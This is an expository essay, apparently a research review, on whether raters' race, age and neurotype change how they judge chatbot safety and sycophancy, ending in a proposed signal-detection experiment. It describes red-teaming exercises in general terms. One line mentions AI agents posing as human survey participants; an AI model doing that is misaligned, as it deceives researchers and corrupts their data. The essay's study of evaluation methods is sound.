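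Each group had so few people that the 95% confidence interval for the 34-point gap runs from roughly 7 to 60 points. The researchers also chose this conversation as an illustration, and a few gaps this large could arise by chance among 350 conversations. Their explanation is convincing because the conversation is about lynching, but 34 points is not the usual difference between Black and White raters.

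The gap also doesn't show that White raters were less likely to notice the reference. Some may have missed it, but others may have recognised it and blamed the user, or decided that the chatbot had done no harm because it hadn't understood the remark.

### Separating groups from individuals

Raw percentages can mislead because each person rated hundreds of conversations. If three people in a group of 25 flag nearly everything, the whole group looks strict, even if the other 22 are typical. Homan and colleagues therefore used a multilevel model, which gives every rater and every conversation its own adjustment:

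tendency to say "unsafe" = overall level + group effects + rater's adjustment + conversation's adjustment + error

A person who flags nearly everything gets a high personal adjustment, and an appalling reply gets a high conversation adjustment. The group effect is what members of a group share beyond these adjustments. Because the model estimates how much individuals vary, it doesn't treat 350 ratings from one strict person as 350 independent pieces of evidence about the effect of that person's race or age.

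The researchers fitted several versions of a statistical model to about 100,000 verdicts from 252 raters. Race alone had no clear average effect, but younger raters called more replies unsafe on average. The lynching conversation was an exception, as the oldest group flagged the reply more often than the youngest (67% against 55%). Some combinations of traits also mattered. East Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a reply unsafe, and South Asian women were more likely.

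Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with an 11-point rise for White raters. But there were only ten Indigenous raters, so a few unusual individuals could have strongly influenced the result. A study that happened to include ten autistic raters would have the same problem.

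Demographics explained little of the variation between raters. Converted to the model's underlying scale, the standard deviation between raters was about 0.85 with no demographic information and 0.81 in the version that combined race with the other traits. The standard deviation between conversations was about 0.87, so people of the same race, gender, age and education still differed nearly as much as the conversations did. The comparison is rough because 44 raters had not reported their race.

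The model can also obscure gaps like the one over lynching, because it averages a large difference over one reply with small differences over many others. Homan and colleagues explain how to let the effect of race vary between conversations, but the main models they report instead estimate an average effect for each group, which in some versions can change with severity.

### Later analyses of the same ratings

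Researchers still use the DICES ratings, although the chatbot is obsolete and the first analyses date from 2023. In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called DiADEM to predict which raters would disagree and about what. The network learns how much weight to give each demographic trait. Race and age were the most influential, both in DICES and in VOICED, a dataset about political offence. On DICES, the predicted and actual amounts of disagreement had a correlation of 0.75. Language models prompted to make the same predictions did not reproduce the pattern of human disagreement, so prompting a model is a poor substitute for recruiting a diverse panel of raters.

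DiADEM probably gives race a high weight, despite the earlier finding that race had no clear effect by itself, because it combines information about the rater with information about the conversation. Race can then matter a great deal for some conversations without making any group stricter overall. Because the network also uses the conversation, the correlation of 0.75 does not measure how much demographics explain. "Most influential" means most influential among the recorded traits, which did not include neurotype.

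*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined why DICES raters disagreed. The researchers fitted a short set of rules to each person's labels, such as "unsafe if the reply changes the subject after a false claim", and compared these with rules fitted to the labels of Google's safety experts. Some raters had apparently misread the task and judged the whole conversation, including the user's words, instead of only the chatbot's reply. Others had to decide for themselves whether dodging an offensive remark was good enough, because the instructions did not say. The researchers seem to have used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Google had removed, so some of the misreadings may be carelessness.

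They also compared groups of raters, and one of their examples is close to sycophancy. A user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters as a group called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Presumably almost everyone in both age groups knew that the Earth is round, so they differed in their judgement of whether a chatbot has a duty to say so, not in whether they noticed the error. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated raters labelled unsafe and less educated raters labelled safe.

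### Why averages are small when some gaps are large

Several studies have found that demographics add little once a model accounts for individual raters. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added components for each demographic group to models that predict how particular people label toxic comments. The predictions did not improve significantly. The fallacy in the title is the assumption that a group's average behaviour explains what an individual member will do.

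Average differences between groups also tend to be modest. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated the offensiveness of online comments, probably on a five-point scale. After adjusting for which comments people saw, Black raters' scores were about 0.29 points higher than White raters', and women's scores hardly differed from men's.

Demographics can account for little of the variance in labels even when the gap between groups is large. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of tweets labelled for sexism, differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in labels, leaving 8% for demographics and random error together. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. At that ratio, if 1% of White annotators would call a harmless tweet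 sexist, about 5% of Black annotators would. If White annotators were evenly split on a tweet, about 85% of Black annotators would call it sexist. Most tweets are probably either clearly sexist or clearly not, so annotators of every background mostly agree, and the gap appears on the borderline ones.

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, found much the same with hate speech. They compared models that knew the annotators' demographics with models that saw only the text. Demographics made no difference in two of their four main comparisons, and clearly helped only when the researchers trained the model on comments that people mostly agreed about, tested it on comments that people disputed, and used a method designed for demographic information. Even then, the model's score rose only from 64.7 to 66.0, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The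 gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the demographic details among the annotators, so it was real. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) likewise reports much larger improvements on items with high disagreement.

The choice of model also matters, and some results are larger. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings by about 10%, and adding people's survey answers raised the improvement to 22%. People's opinions and behaviour seem to be at least as informative as their demographic group.

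### What a majority vote discards

Suppose five people rate the chatbot's answer about the lynching tree, and two of them call it unsafe. The majority-vote label is "safe", so a filter trained on that label gets the same signal as if nobody had objected.

Majority voting also magnifies differences between rating pools. If individual raters flag this reply as often as they did in DICES, a panel of five White raters would label it "unsafe" about 25% of the time, and a panel of five Black raters about 84% of the time. The gap is 34 points between individuals but 59 points between panels. Replacing one of the five White raters with a Black rater raises the chance of an "unsafe" label only to 36%, so including one person from the affected group usually doesn't change the label.

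A company can instead keep the distribution of labels. For the lynching reply, it would record that 59% of raters said "unsafe", 34% said "safe" and 8% were unsure, and train a model to predict those proportions. This takes many raters, because with only five, each vote moves the result by 20 percentage points. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 40 people judged each conversation in the larger set. About a quarter of the conversations split them nearly evenly, so a majority vote of five raters on those conversations would be close to random.

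However, some minority votes aren't worth preserving. Nineteen people in that experiment took part twice, four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

Another option is to model each rater separately and decide afterwards whose predicted opinions should count. That takes many labels per person and a good deal of personal data. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, propose a method that needs only each annotator's group membership and lets developers choose how much weight each group gets. (Rizvi and colleagues' weights, based on psychological tests, are a variation on this idea.)

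Reporting results by group is simpler and would have shown both the 36% and the 70%. But *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns that grouping people can hide the variation within a group. For example, three in ten Black raters did not call the lynching reply unsafe. A single figure for "autistic raters" would probably hide at least as much disagreement, judging by how divided Wohn and colleagues' interviewees were.

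Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to those of the majority, so that a reply counts as unsafe if it breaks any group's rule. This can flag more replies as unsafe, but never fewer. Some extra false alarms may be acceptable in a hate speech filter, but the method would work badly for sycophancy, because a chatbot would learn to withhold deserved praise whenever one group found praise suspicious.

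None of these methods records why someone objected. In *label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to reflect on how their position shaped their judgements. Their answers included information that a list of demographic traits would have missed, and some workers changed their minds. The exercise also exposed them emotionally, which is a heavy demand to make of people paid to label chatbot answers.

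### Matching raters to the people a harm targets

If people judge attacks on their own group differently, a company can assign those attacks to raters from that group. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*, where 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Two annotators from that group then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule against such content. If their ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third annotator from the group read both explanations and gave another rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

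To test the matching, they also had outsiders judge some of these conversations. They report that matching produced more sensitive annotations. In-group annotators may have recognised insults that outsiders missed, or they may have been readier to call a doubtful remark a violation. We can't tell which from a higher rate of objections without an independent standard for what counts as an insult. The researchers also argue that the targeted group's judgements have more legitimacy, which is the better argument for giving more weight to autistic annotators' labels as well.

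Weidinger and colleagues also split the attacks on each group evenly between red-teamers who belonged to it and those who did not. They expected members of the group to know the common stereotypes better and so write more realistic attacks. An autistic red-teamer might have the same advantage in getting a chatbot to patronise an autistic user. Skill in provoking that fault wouldn't imply any special skill in noticing faults elsewhere.

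For medical and public-interest topics, STAR matched raters by profession instead, using medical professionals and fact-checkers. This seems right, since judging whether a dose is dangerous requires knowledge of dosing.

The instructions raters are given probably matter as much as who the raters are. The STAR researchers sorted a sample of their conversations by theme, together with real conversations in which users had flagged undesirable behaviour. Advice and recommendations made up 954 of the 3,165 user-flagged conversations, but only 52 of the 3,976 from STAR. A chatbot is most likely to flatter someone's bad plan when it is giving advice, so a team told to look for racism and sexism will find little of that flattery, whoever is on the team.

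### How large a neurotype effect might be

If neurotype works like race or age, autistic and non-autistic raters would give similar safety ratings on average, differing by perhaps a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale. Individuals within each group would differ much more than the group averages would. On a few borderline replies, especially ones about autism, the gap between the groups could reach 30 percentage points or more. One example might be a chatbot telling an autistic user to stay home from a party.

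The analogy is much weaker for factual errors. The large gaps in these studies concern offence and harm, where a rater's history affects how they interpret a remark and how serious it seems. The library's invented opening date is wrong whoever reads it, and nothing suggests that the effects of race or age are a good guide to how neurotype affects whether a rater thinks to check the date.

DICES can't fill this gap because it has no questions about flattery, hedging or unjustified confidence. The closest is a single question about misinformation, and only about 7% of the 350 conversations were on that topic. Homan and colleagues also merged all the safety questions into one verdict, so a group that was unusually good at spotting false claims would not have stood out.

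Expertise may matter more than any of the recorded traits. Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the 350 conversations, and nearly always the experts said "unsafe" where the majority said "safe". These experts write the rating guidelines, so part of the gap may reflect stricter standards rather than a better ability to notice failures.

The analogy could also understate the effect of neurotype. Race and age affect ratings mainly through experience and values, whereas researchers define neurotypes partly by differences in attention, perception and communication. Unlike race, those differences could affect whether a rater compares the café's rent with its takings. The demographic studies don't indicate whether they would help or hinder.

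## An experiment that would compare neurotypes directly

The effects of raters' race and age are only indirect evidence about neurotype. To measure a neurotype effect, researchers would have to give autistic and neurotypical raters the same AI answers, with known faults, and compare which faults each group notices. The design below is an original proposal that nobody has run.

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways of measuring sycophancy and objected that researchers were not evaluating how people perceive it. The Social Sycophancy Scale has since filled part of that gap, but it leaves open whether perceptions differ by neurotype.

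### The answers

Each rater would read 80 chatbot answers one at a time, 40 with a planted fault and 40 without. The faults would be sycophancy, over-hedging, misleading confidence and factual error, with ten answers for each. Every faulty answer would have a version without the fault that answers the same question in much the same words, and each rater would see only one of the two.

| Fault | Faulty answer | Sound twin |
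|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Praises the café plan and omits that the rent exceeds the takings | Gives the same praise and points out the £500 gap |
| Over-hedging | Water may boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain, but sources differ | Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain; how much lower depends on the height |
| Misleading confidence | Yes, you can add memory to your laptop | You can probably add memory, since most versions have a spare slot |
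| Factual error | Water boils at a higher temperature on a high mountain | Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain |

Both café answers include the praise so that a rater who objects only to gushing can't use it to tell them apart. The sound laptop answer includes a justified hedge to identify raters who simply dislike hedges. Some of the sycophantic answers should be cool in tone, because Cheng and colleagues found that flattery can work without warmth.

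The twins should also match in length and readability. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of how people tell AI answers from human ones, measured such features with software and coded redundancy and factual errors by hand. Raters would get a short note of relevant facts with each question, such as the share of laptops with a spare slot. Real raters seldom get this help, but without it the experiment would partly test raters' knowledge of the subject.

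A panel of autistic and non-autistic people with relevant expertise could decide beforehand which answers are faulty and discard any pair they disagreed about. An AI model would be a poor substitute, because when Gupta and Buryi had models score chatbot answers, the scores fell short of their reliability standard on four dimensions, including stereotyping and infantilisation.

### Comments first, questions later

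In the first part, raters would flag or pass each answer and comment on it. The instructions wouldn't mention flattery, hedging or confidence. In the second part, raters would see the same answers again with specific questions, such as whether the answer sounds more certain than the facts justify and, if so, how much that matters. The questions have to come second because they reveal what to look for.

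A group difference might appear in only one part of the experiment. *Spontaneous theory of mind in autism* (Onda, Ichwansyah and colleagues, 2024) describes a theory that autistic people's social difficulties come from a lack of immediate, spontaneous mindreading. The theory is somewhat doubtful, because other researchers have failed to replicate the effects behind it even in neurotypical adults. If it is right, though, autistic raters might mention flattery less often in their comments but still recognise it when asked.

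A second reading also gives everyone another chance to spot the missing £500, so the second part should include some new answers. If raters identify faults in the new answers about as often as in the repeated ones, the improvement came from the questions, not the rereading.

The comments would show whether a rater flagged an answer for the right reason. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) labelled sycophancy phrase by phrase, and a similar method would work here. The researchers would record in advance which phrase or omission makes each answer faulty, so that a comment like "too chirpy" doesn't count as finding the missing £500. Coders shouldn't know who wrote the comments, and should use one set of categories for everyone. Dando and colleagues coded their autistic and non-autistic participants' comments separately, so they could not compare the two groups' reasoning directly.

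The experiment should count the failures raters catch, because their own accounts of how they judge can be unreliable. In Dando and colleagues' study, autistic participants indicated on a rating scale that they relied mainly on what the woman in the video said, but many of their comments were about her body language.

### Noticing more or complaining more

Signal detection theory separates a rater's ability to tell faulty answers from sound ones (sensitivity, or d′) from their readiness to flag anything at all (the response criterion, or c). Both come from the same two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty answers that a rater flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound answers that they flag. The standard formulas, as given in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, are:

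d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means guessing. A positive c means that the rater is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that they flag readily. Here are three imaginary groups:

| Group | Faulty answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
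| Reluctant | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| Ready | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Perceptive | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

For the reluctant group, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(20%) is −0.84, which gives a d′ of about 1.37 and a c of +0.16. Out of 40 faulty and 40 sound answers, an average member flags 28 of the faulty ones and 8 of the sound ones. An average member of the ready group flags 32 and 12, catching four more faults but also raising four more false alarms. Both judge about 60 of the 80 answers correctly, and only the perceptive group is better at noticing faults.

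People's criterion can shift while their sensitivity stays the same. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, which are meant to teach people to recognise fake news. When the true and fake items were comparable, players called more of both the fake and the true news false, and were no better at telling them apart.

With "lying" as the flag, the formulas give a d′ of −0.17 for the autistic group and 0.39 for the non-autistic group in Dando and colleagues' lie-detection study. The criteria (c) were 0.56 and 0.34. The autistic group was therefore worse at telling lies from truth and perhaps also less willing to accuse, though the difference in c could easily be chance. Each participant watched only one video, so these figures describe whole groups, and individual variation can't be calculated. The proposed experiment would give each rater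 80 answers mainly to make that calculation possible.

A rater who never flags a sound answer has a false-alarm rate of zero, which makes z infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of answers, so 0 out of 40 becomes 0.5 out of 41.

Pairwise comparisons, the usual format in chatbot training, wouldn't work as the main task. A rater who has to pick one of two answers can't report finding no fault, so c would measure only a preference for whichever answer came first.

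### How many raters

The smaller the difference between groups, the more people it takes to detect it. For a comparison of two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed is roughly:

raters per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (standardised difference)²

The standardised difference is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. The last column of the table assumes that d′ has a standard deviation of 0.5 between raters, that both groups flag 20% of sound answers, and that the less perceptive group catches 70% of faults.

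| Standardised difference | Raters per group | Faults caught by the more perceptive group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 100 | 77% |
| 0.3 | about 175 | 75% |
| 0.2 | about 394 | 73% |

Most of the experiments comparing autistic and non-autistic adults had far fewer people. *When 2 become 1* tested how well 58 people could tell whether speech was in sync with a video. The autistic group's average d′ was higher, at 1.45 against 1.34. The standardised difference was 0.22, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.31 to 0.74, so the result is consistent with a large autistic advantage or a modest disadvantage.

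The table's numbers are also optimistic, because 80 answers measure a person's d′ only roughly. Under the same assumptions, this noise would shrink a true standardised difference of 0.3 to about 0.26, and detecting it would take about 240 raters per group. For a single fault, with only ten faulty and ten sound answers, the difference would shrink to about 0.19, and detecting it would take about 440 raters per group.

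Showing that neurotype makes no important difference also takes a large sample. Even if the true difference were zero, researchers would need about 430 raters per group for an 80% chance of ruling out measured differences bigger than 0.2 in either direction. A sensible target is therefore 440 per group, or 1,760 people across autistic, ADHD, dyslexic and neurotypical groups. At the £30 that Crompton and colleagues paid each participant, that would cost about £53,000. If money is short, dropping the ADHD and dyslexic groups would be better than shrinking all four.

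The main comparison, specified in advance, should be between autistic and neurotypical raters. Testing all three neurodivergent groups against the neurotypical group with equal weight would require a stricter significance level and about a third more people in each group.

### Individuals behind the average

Autistic raters' average d′ could be 0.15 higher than neurotypical raters' because every autistic rater was slightly better. The same difference could arise if nine in ten were no different from neurotypical raters and one in ten had a d′ of 2.87, enough to catch 98% of faults at the same false alarm rate. In the second case, an employer would want to find those few people, and a diagnosis would be a poor way to do so.

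Something like this happened in Kobayashi and colleagues' dot-counting task, where nine people accounted for the whole group difference. Flinders University's *Are autistic adults more vulnerable to criminal exploitation?* (2024) describes a similar pattern. In that study, 102 autistic and 95 non-autistic adults played a part in unfolding scenarios where other people's behaviour looked increasingly criminal. The groups became suspicious about equally often and equally fast. But a few autistic participants scored lower on a mindreading test than any non-autistic participant, and people who were worse at mindreading, autistic or not, were worse at recognising suspicious behaviour.

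Researchers should therefore publish every rater's d′ and c and the spread within each group. They should also invite the highest and lowest scorers back to judge a new set of answers. Some raters will have scored well by luck, and a subgroup that doesn't reappear on the second test was probably due to chance.

### Who goes in the autistic group

The cheapest way to recruit hundreds of raters for an autistic group is to give an online panel an autistic-traits questionnaire and take the highest scorers, but some of those people may not be autistic. Banker and colleagues compared 56 autistic adults whose diagnoses clinicians had confirmed in person with 56 high scorers and 56 low scorers recruited online. According to their preprint, the high scorers reported about as many autistic traits as the diagnosed group but more social anxiety and avoidance.

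The participants also played a bargaining game in which they could sometimes raise later offers by refusing the current one. The diagnosed group was less aware of this control, while the high and low scorers were equally aware of it. Anyone using the high scorers as stand-ins for autistic people would have concluded that autism made no difference.

The final version appeared in *Nature Mental Health* in 2025. *New study finds online self-reports may not accurately reflect clinical autism diagnoses* (Dolan, 2025) quotes two of the researchers as surprised that the diagnosed participants' ratings of their own traits were unrelated to clinicians' ratings.

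The online participants played at home, while most of the diagnosed participants did the tasks in a brain scanner. Nobody with a confirmed diagnosis took part online, so some of the differences in this comparison could come from the setting. Still, other work supports the same conclusion. *Gender Identity Profiles in Autistic and Non‐Autistic Cisgender and Gender Diverse Youth* criticises an earlier study in which 73% of a high-trait group had depression, compared with 26% of a low-trait group. The survey in *Is There a Relationship Between Cyber-Dependent Crime, Autistic-Like Traits and Autism?* linked higher autistic-like traits to a greater risk of committing cybercrime but an autism diagnosis to a lower one, though only 23 of its 290 participants said they were autistic.

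Identifying as autistic is different from merely scoring high on a screening questionnaire. Ahuvia and colleagues found that more than 93% of both self-identified and diagnosed participants passed the threshold on an autism screening questionnaire. This is somewhat reassuring, but it compares one set of self-reports with another, and nobody checked the diagnoses.

The best compromise is to recruit people who report a formal diagnosis, ask who made it and when, and confirm the diagnosis through clinics or documents for perhaps a quarter of them. The confirmed group should do the same task at home as everyone else, which would remove the problem with the scanner. Self-identified autistic people could form another group, analysed separately.

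Every participant could also fill in the Comprehensive Autistic Trait Inventory, which English, Poulsen and colleagues (2025) tested on more than 2,600 autistic and non-autistic adults in *Psychometric evaluation of the Comprehensive Autistic Trait Inventory*. The scores should describe the groups rather than determine who belongs to them. Crompton and colleagues excluded non-autistic volunteers with high trait scores, which keeps out undiagnosed autistic people but also makes the two groups more different than they really are. Analysing the results with and without high-scoring non-autistic participants would show whether excluding them changes the findings.

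Some participants may be fraudulent. *Data Integrity Issues With Web-Based Studies* describes suspected impostors in a study of autistic and non-autistic adults, whose first emails were mostly about payment and who couldn't give details of their experiences. *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* warns that AI agents can now complete surveys much as a person would. This would be a particular problem here, because the experiment would then measure how well one AI model detects another's flattery. A short video or text interview before the task would help, as long as the interviewer doesn't treat an unusual manner as a sign of fraud.

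### Other explanations

An age difference between the groups could be mistaken for an effect of neurotype. In *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, older and younger adults were about equally good at telling liars from truth-tellers, but older adults were more inclined to believe people. The two groups' criteria for judging that someone was lying differed by 0.52 standard deviations. An autistic group that was much younger than its comparison group might therefore flag more answers because of age rather than autism.

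Gender is harder to balance. In Crompton and colleagues' replication, 75% of the non-autistic participants were women, compared with 51% of the autistic ones, and another 31% of the autistic group were non-binary. *Sex differences in autism spectrum disorder* reports that autistic women rated their own traits higher than autistic men did, while clinicians rated the women's traits lower. Selecting participants by questionnaire could therefore produce a different mix of men and women than selecting them by clinical assessment.

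The researchers should match the groups on age, gender and verbal IQ where they can, and measure anxiety, ADHD, native language and experience with chatbots. Experience could matter because someone who uses ChatGPT every day has probably learned to ignore "What a great question!" *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, found that neither age nor previous use of a chatbot for medical advice was significantly related to trust, while accuracy mattered a great deal. This is a little evidence that experience may not matter much, but trust is an average over answers, and an experienced user might trust chatbots no less and still be better at picking out the bad answers.

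If dyslexia makes long answers harder to judge because reading them is slow, statistically adjusting for reading speed would remove the effect under study. The researchers should report results with and without this adjustment. They should also let raters take breaks and use their usual reading software, unless they want to measure stamina.

Participants might also guess the hypothesis. An advertisement for "autistic people to test AI" could attract volunteers who already believe they see through flattery and might try harder to prove it. It would be better to invite people to rate chatbot answers, take their neurotype from information the panel already holds, and leave the trait questionnaire until the end, as Dando and colleagues did. The researchers could then ask participants what they thought the study was about and explain its purpose. The factual errors are a further check, because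 a group that was simply trying harder should catch more of those too.

### What each result would mean

Like Crompton and colleagues, the researchers should set out in advance how they would interpret each outcome. Their list might look like this:

| Result for autistic raters, compared with neurotypical raters | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Higher d′ for one or more of the three stylistic faults, but not for factual errors | Supports a specific advantage in noticing those faults |
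| Higher d′ for all four kinds of fault | Supports a neurotype effect, but probably one of general care or ability |
| Higher d′ in the first part only | Supports a difference in what raters mention unprompted; a question on the form could remove it |
| Same d′, lower c | Weakens the claim: they complain more readily but discriminate no better |
| Higher d′ only among high scorers on a questionnaire, or only before matching | Weakens the claim: anxiety, age or something else may be responsible |
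| Difference in d′ reliably within 0.2 standard deviations of zero for every fault | Refutes an average difference large enough to matter much |
| Lower d′ | Refutes an autistic advantage, though neurotype would still matter |

A result that is merely not significant does not belong in any of these rows. A confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.4, for example, would mean the study was too small.

A positive result should also hold, at least in direction, in the group with confirmed diagnoses. It should also hold in a second experiment with new answers, because forty faults are a small sample of what chatbots get wrong, and a group could do well on the café and laptop examples without doing well on others. A negative result would apply only to short written answers about other people's problems. Autistic users might still react differently to a chatbot that had flattered them for weeks about their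 own.

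## Recruiting raters and red-teamers

Nobody has run that experiment, but companies are hiring raters now, and a company that wants autistic raters can't rely on chance to supply them. Hartman and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of adults have an autism diagnosis. If a company recruits at random and gives each item to three raters, the chance that at least one of the three is autistic is:

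1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

If 1% of raters are autistic and three raters judge each item, two of the three would be autistic on only about 3 items in 10,000, so autistic raters would almost never decide a majority vote on their own. A random pool of 100 people would include no autistic person 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a company would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of having at least one. Autistic people would have to make up about 21% of the pool for half of all items to have an autistic rater.

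Real rater pools are not random samples. Rating from home may appeal to people who find offices difficult, so the true share could be well above 1%, but companies seldom know what it is.

### When a mixed team finds more

A red team needs only one member to find a fault, so a minority too small to win a vote can still affect what the team finds. If each of ten testers independently has a 5% chance of finding a particular fault, the team has a 40% chance of finding it (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Replacing two of them with autistic testers who each have a 15% chance raises the team's chance to 52% (1 − 0.95⁸ × 0.85²). If the chances are reversed, with 15% for non-autistic testers and 5% for autistic testers, the same replacement lowers the team's chance from 80% to 75%.

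These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The table shows the chance that teams of ten with different mixes of neurotypes would find each kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | No autistic testers | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic testers find it more often | 40% | 52% | 66% | 80% |
| Non-autistic testers find it more often | 80% | 75% | 66% | 40% |
| Average, if both kinds are equally common | 60% | 64% | 66% | 60% |

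A mixed team does best on average because each extra tester of the same kind adds less than the one before. This holds only if each group is better at finding one kind of fault. If one group were better at finding both kinds, every replacement from the other group would make the team worse, and if the groups were equally good, the mix wouldn't matter. A company could also get most of the improvement from 40% to 52% by adding four more ordinary testers, without knowing anyone's neurotype.

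The calculation assumes that testers succeed or fail independently, but people with similar habits may miss the same things. In the extreme case, all ten original testers would notice the same 5% of faults, so ten would find no more than one. Two newcomers who together noticed 15% would then raise the team's total to between 15% and 20%, depending on the overlap. Adding different testers therefore helps most when the existing team thinks alike, though neurotype is only one way they might differ. There is little research on how mixed teams of autistic and non-autistic people work together. Lieu (2023) reviewed 29 studies in *The Double-Edged Sword of Autism in Work Teams* and concluded that researchers had neglected such teams.

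### Doing nothing, or removing barriers

A company could defend leaving its recruitment as it is for catching factual errors, hedging and ordinary flattery, because the evidence doesn't show that autistic raters would catch more or fewer of them. That choice is harder to defend for faults that mainly affect neurodivergent users, such as advising a user to stay home from a party because they are autistic. A pool of 100 raters may well include nobody who has ever received such advice.

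Companies can also remove whatever keeps neurodivergent people out of the work or makes it harder for them to do well. This makes sense even if neurodivergent raters have no special talent, because a company loses good raters whenever it rejects them for irrelevant reasons.

*Using selection tests to hire autistic employees* (Whelpley, Fezzey and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which autistic applicants scored lower than neurotypical ones when people watched their interviews on video. When other people read transcripts of the same interviews, the autistic applicants scored higher. A rater's work is mostly reading and writing, so how an applicant comes across on video should matter very little.

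However, replacing the interview with a standard test may not help. Whelpley and colleagues gave three common kinds of test to 107 autistic and 99 neurotypical adults, nearly all employed. The largest gap in ability scores was on a situational judgement test, which asks people to choose the best and worst responses to problems at work. Autistic respondents averaged 0.57 points on it, compared with 4.24 for neurotypical respondents, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. Autistic respondents also scored lower on general mental ability and on some personality traits, such as conscientiousness.

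There are good reasons to be cautious about these gaps. The situational test was for customer service jobs, and the researchers say the gap in mental ability is probably specific to their sample. The autistic group's answers to the personality questions were also strangely inconsistent, with a reliability of 0.10 for agreeableness, compared with 0.82 in the neurotypical group. The questions may mean something different to autistic people, or some participants may have answered carelessly or dishonestly. The researchers recruited everyone online within four days and acknowledge that some people may have misreported a diagnosis. They suggest using work samples, in which applicants do part of the actual job, and this advice doesn't depend on the exact figures.

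Companies could cheaply provide the raters they hire with written instructions, flexible hours, quiet working conditions and a box on the form for "something else is wrong". *Workplace Accommodations and Employment Outcomes Among Employees With Autism* (Heinze, 2025) reviewed ten studies and found that accommodations were generally associated with better outcomes, though most of the studies had small samples and relied on self-reports. These accommodations should be available to all raters, with or without a diagnosis, and a company shouldn't dismiss raters merely for disagreeing with the majority.

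### Recruiting people whom the faults affect

The strongest case for recruiting by neurotype is for finding faults in how a model treats neurodivergent people. A company could pay autistic people to write prompts that mention autism and check the replies for condescension, and ask dyslexic people whether long answers are usable. As with STAR's matched annotators, the argument is based on legitimacy, so it holds even if these raters notice no more faults than other people do.

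Lutz and Weyl (2026) offer a model for this in *Red teaming with faith leaders*. They held a workshop in which 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders red-teamed ChatGPT-5, because many people turn to religious leaders in a crisis and some now ask chatbots for spiritual guidance. The leaders found harms to communities as well as to individuals, which is a difference in what the testers considered harmful.

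Autistic people can disagree about the same answer, so a panel like this needs more than one or two people. If 60% of autistic users would object to an answer, a panel of ten could easily produce anywhere from four to eight objections. A company with a small panel should therefore use it to discover problems and read its members' reasons, then survey a larger group to estimate how common each objection is.

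### Claims that autistic analysts find more

Choosing raters by neurotype for their supposed talent needs much stronger evidence. auticon, an IT company with more than 350 autistic consultants, markets this talent. Its *Data Annotation for AI Systems* promises annotators who are good at "noticing what others overlook", and the company's services include evaluating chatbot answers and providing feedback for reward models. The page cites no study. It includes praise from clients, including a manager at Royal Schiphol Group who credits the annotators' focus and eye for detail, but these clients may not have compared the annotators with anyone else.

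Most of the numbers in circulation are about productivity. In JPMorgan Chase's promotional video *Smarter Faster*, the head of the bank's autism programme says autistic employees were 48% more productive after six months than colleagues with five to fifteen years' experience. The figure appears to come from the programme's first cohort of four people. The video also says the two groups' work was equal in quality, so even if the figure is right, it is evidence of speed, not better fault-finding.

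The claim then grew. *Where Autistic Workers Thrive* (Eng, 2018) quotes the same executive as saying that autistic employees did 48% to 140% more work, depending on the role. auticon credits the bank with "48% faster job performance and 92% more productivity". The consultancy HFS Research (2024) cites "some research" for a range of 90% to 140%, which it applies to neurodiverse teams in general.

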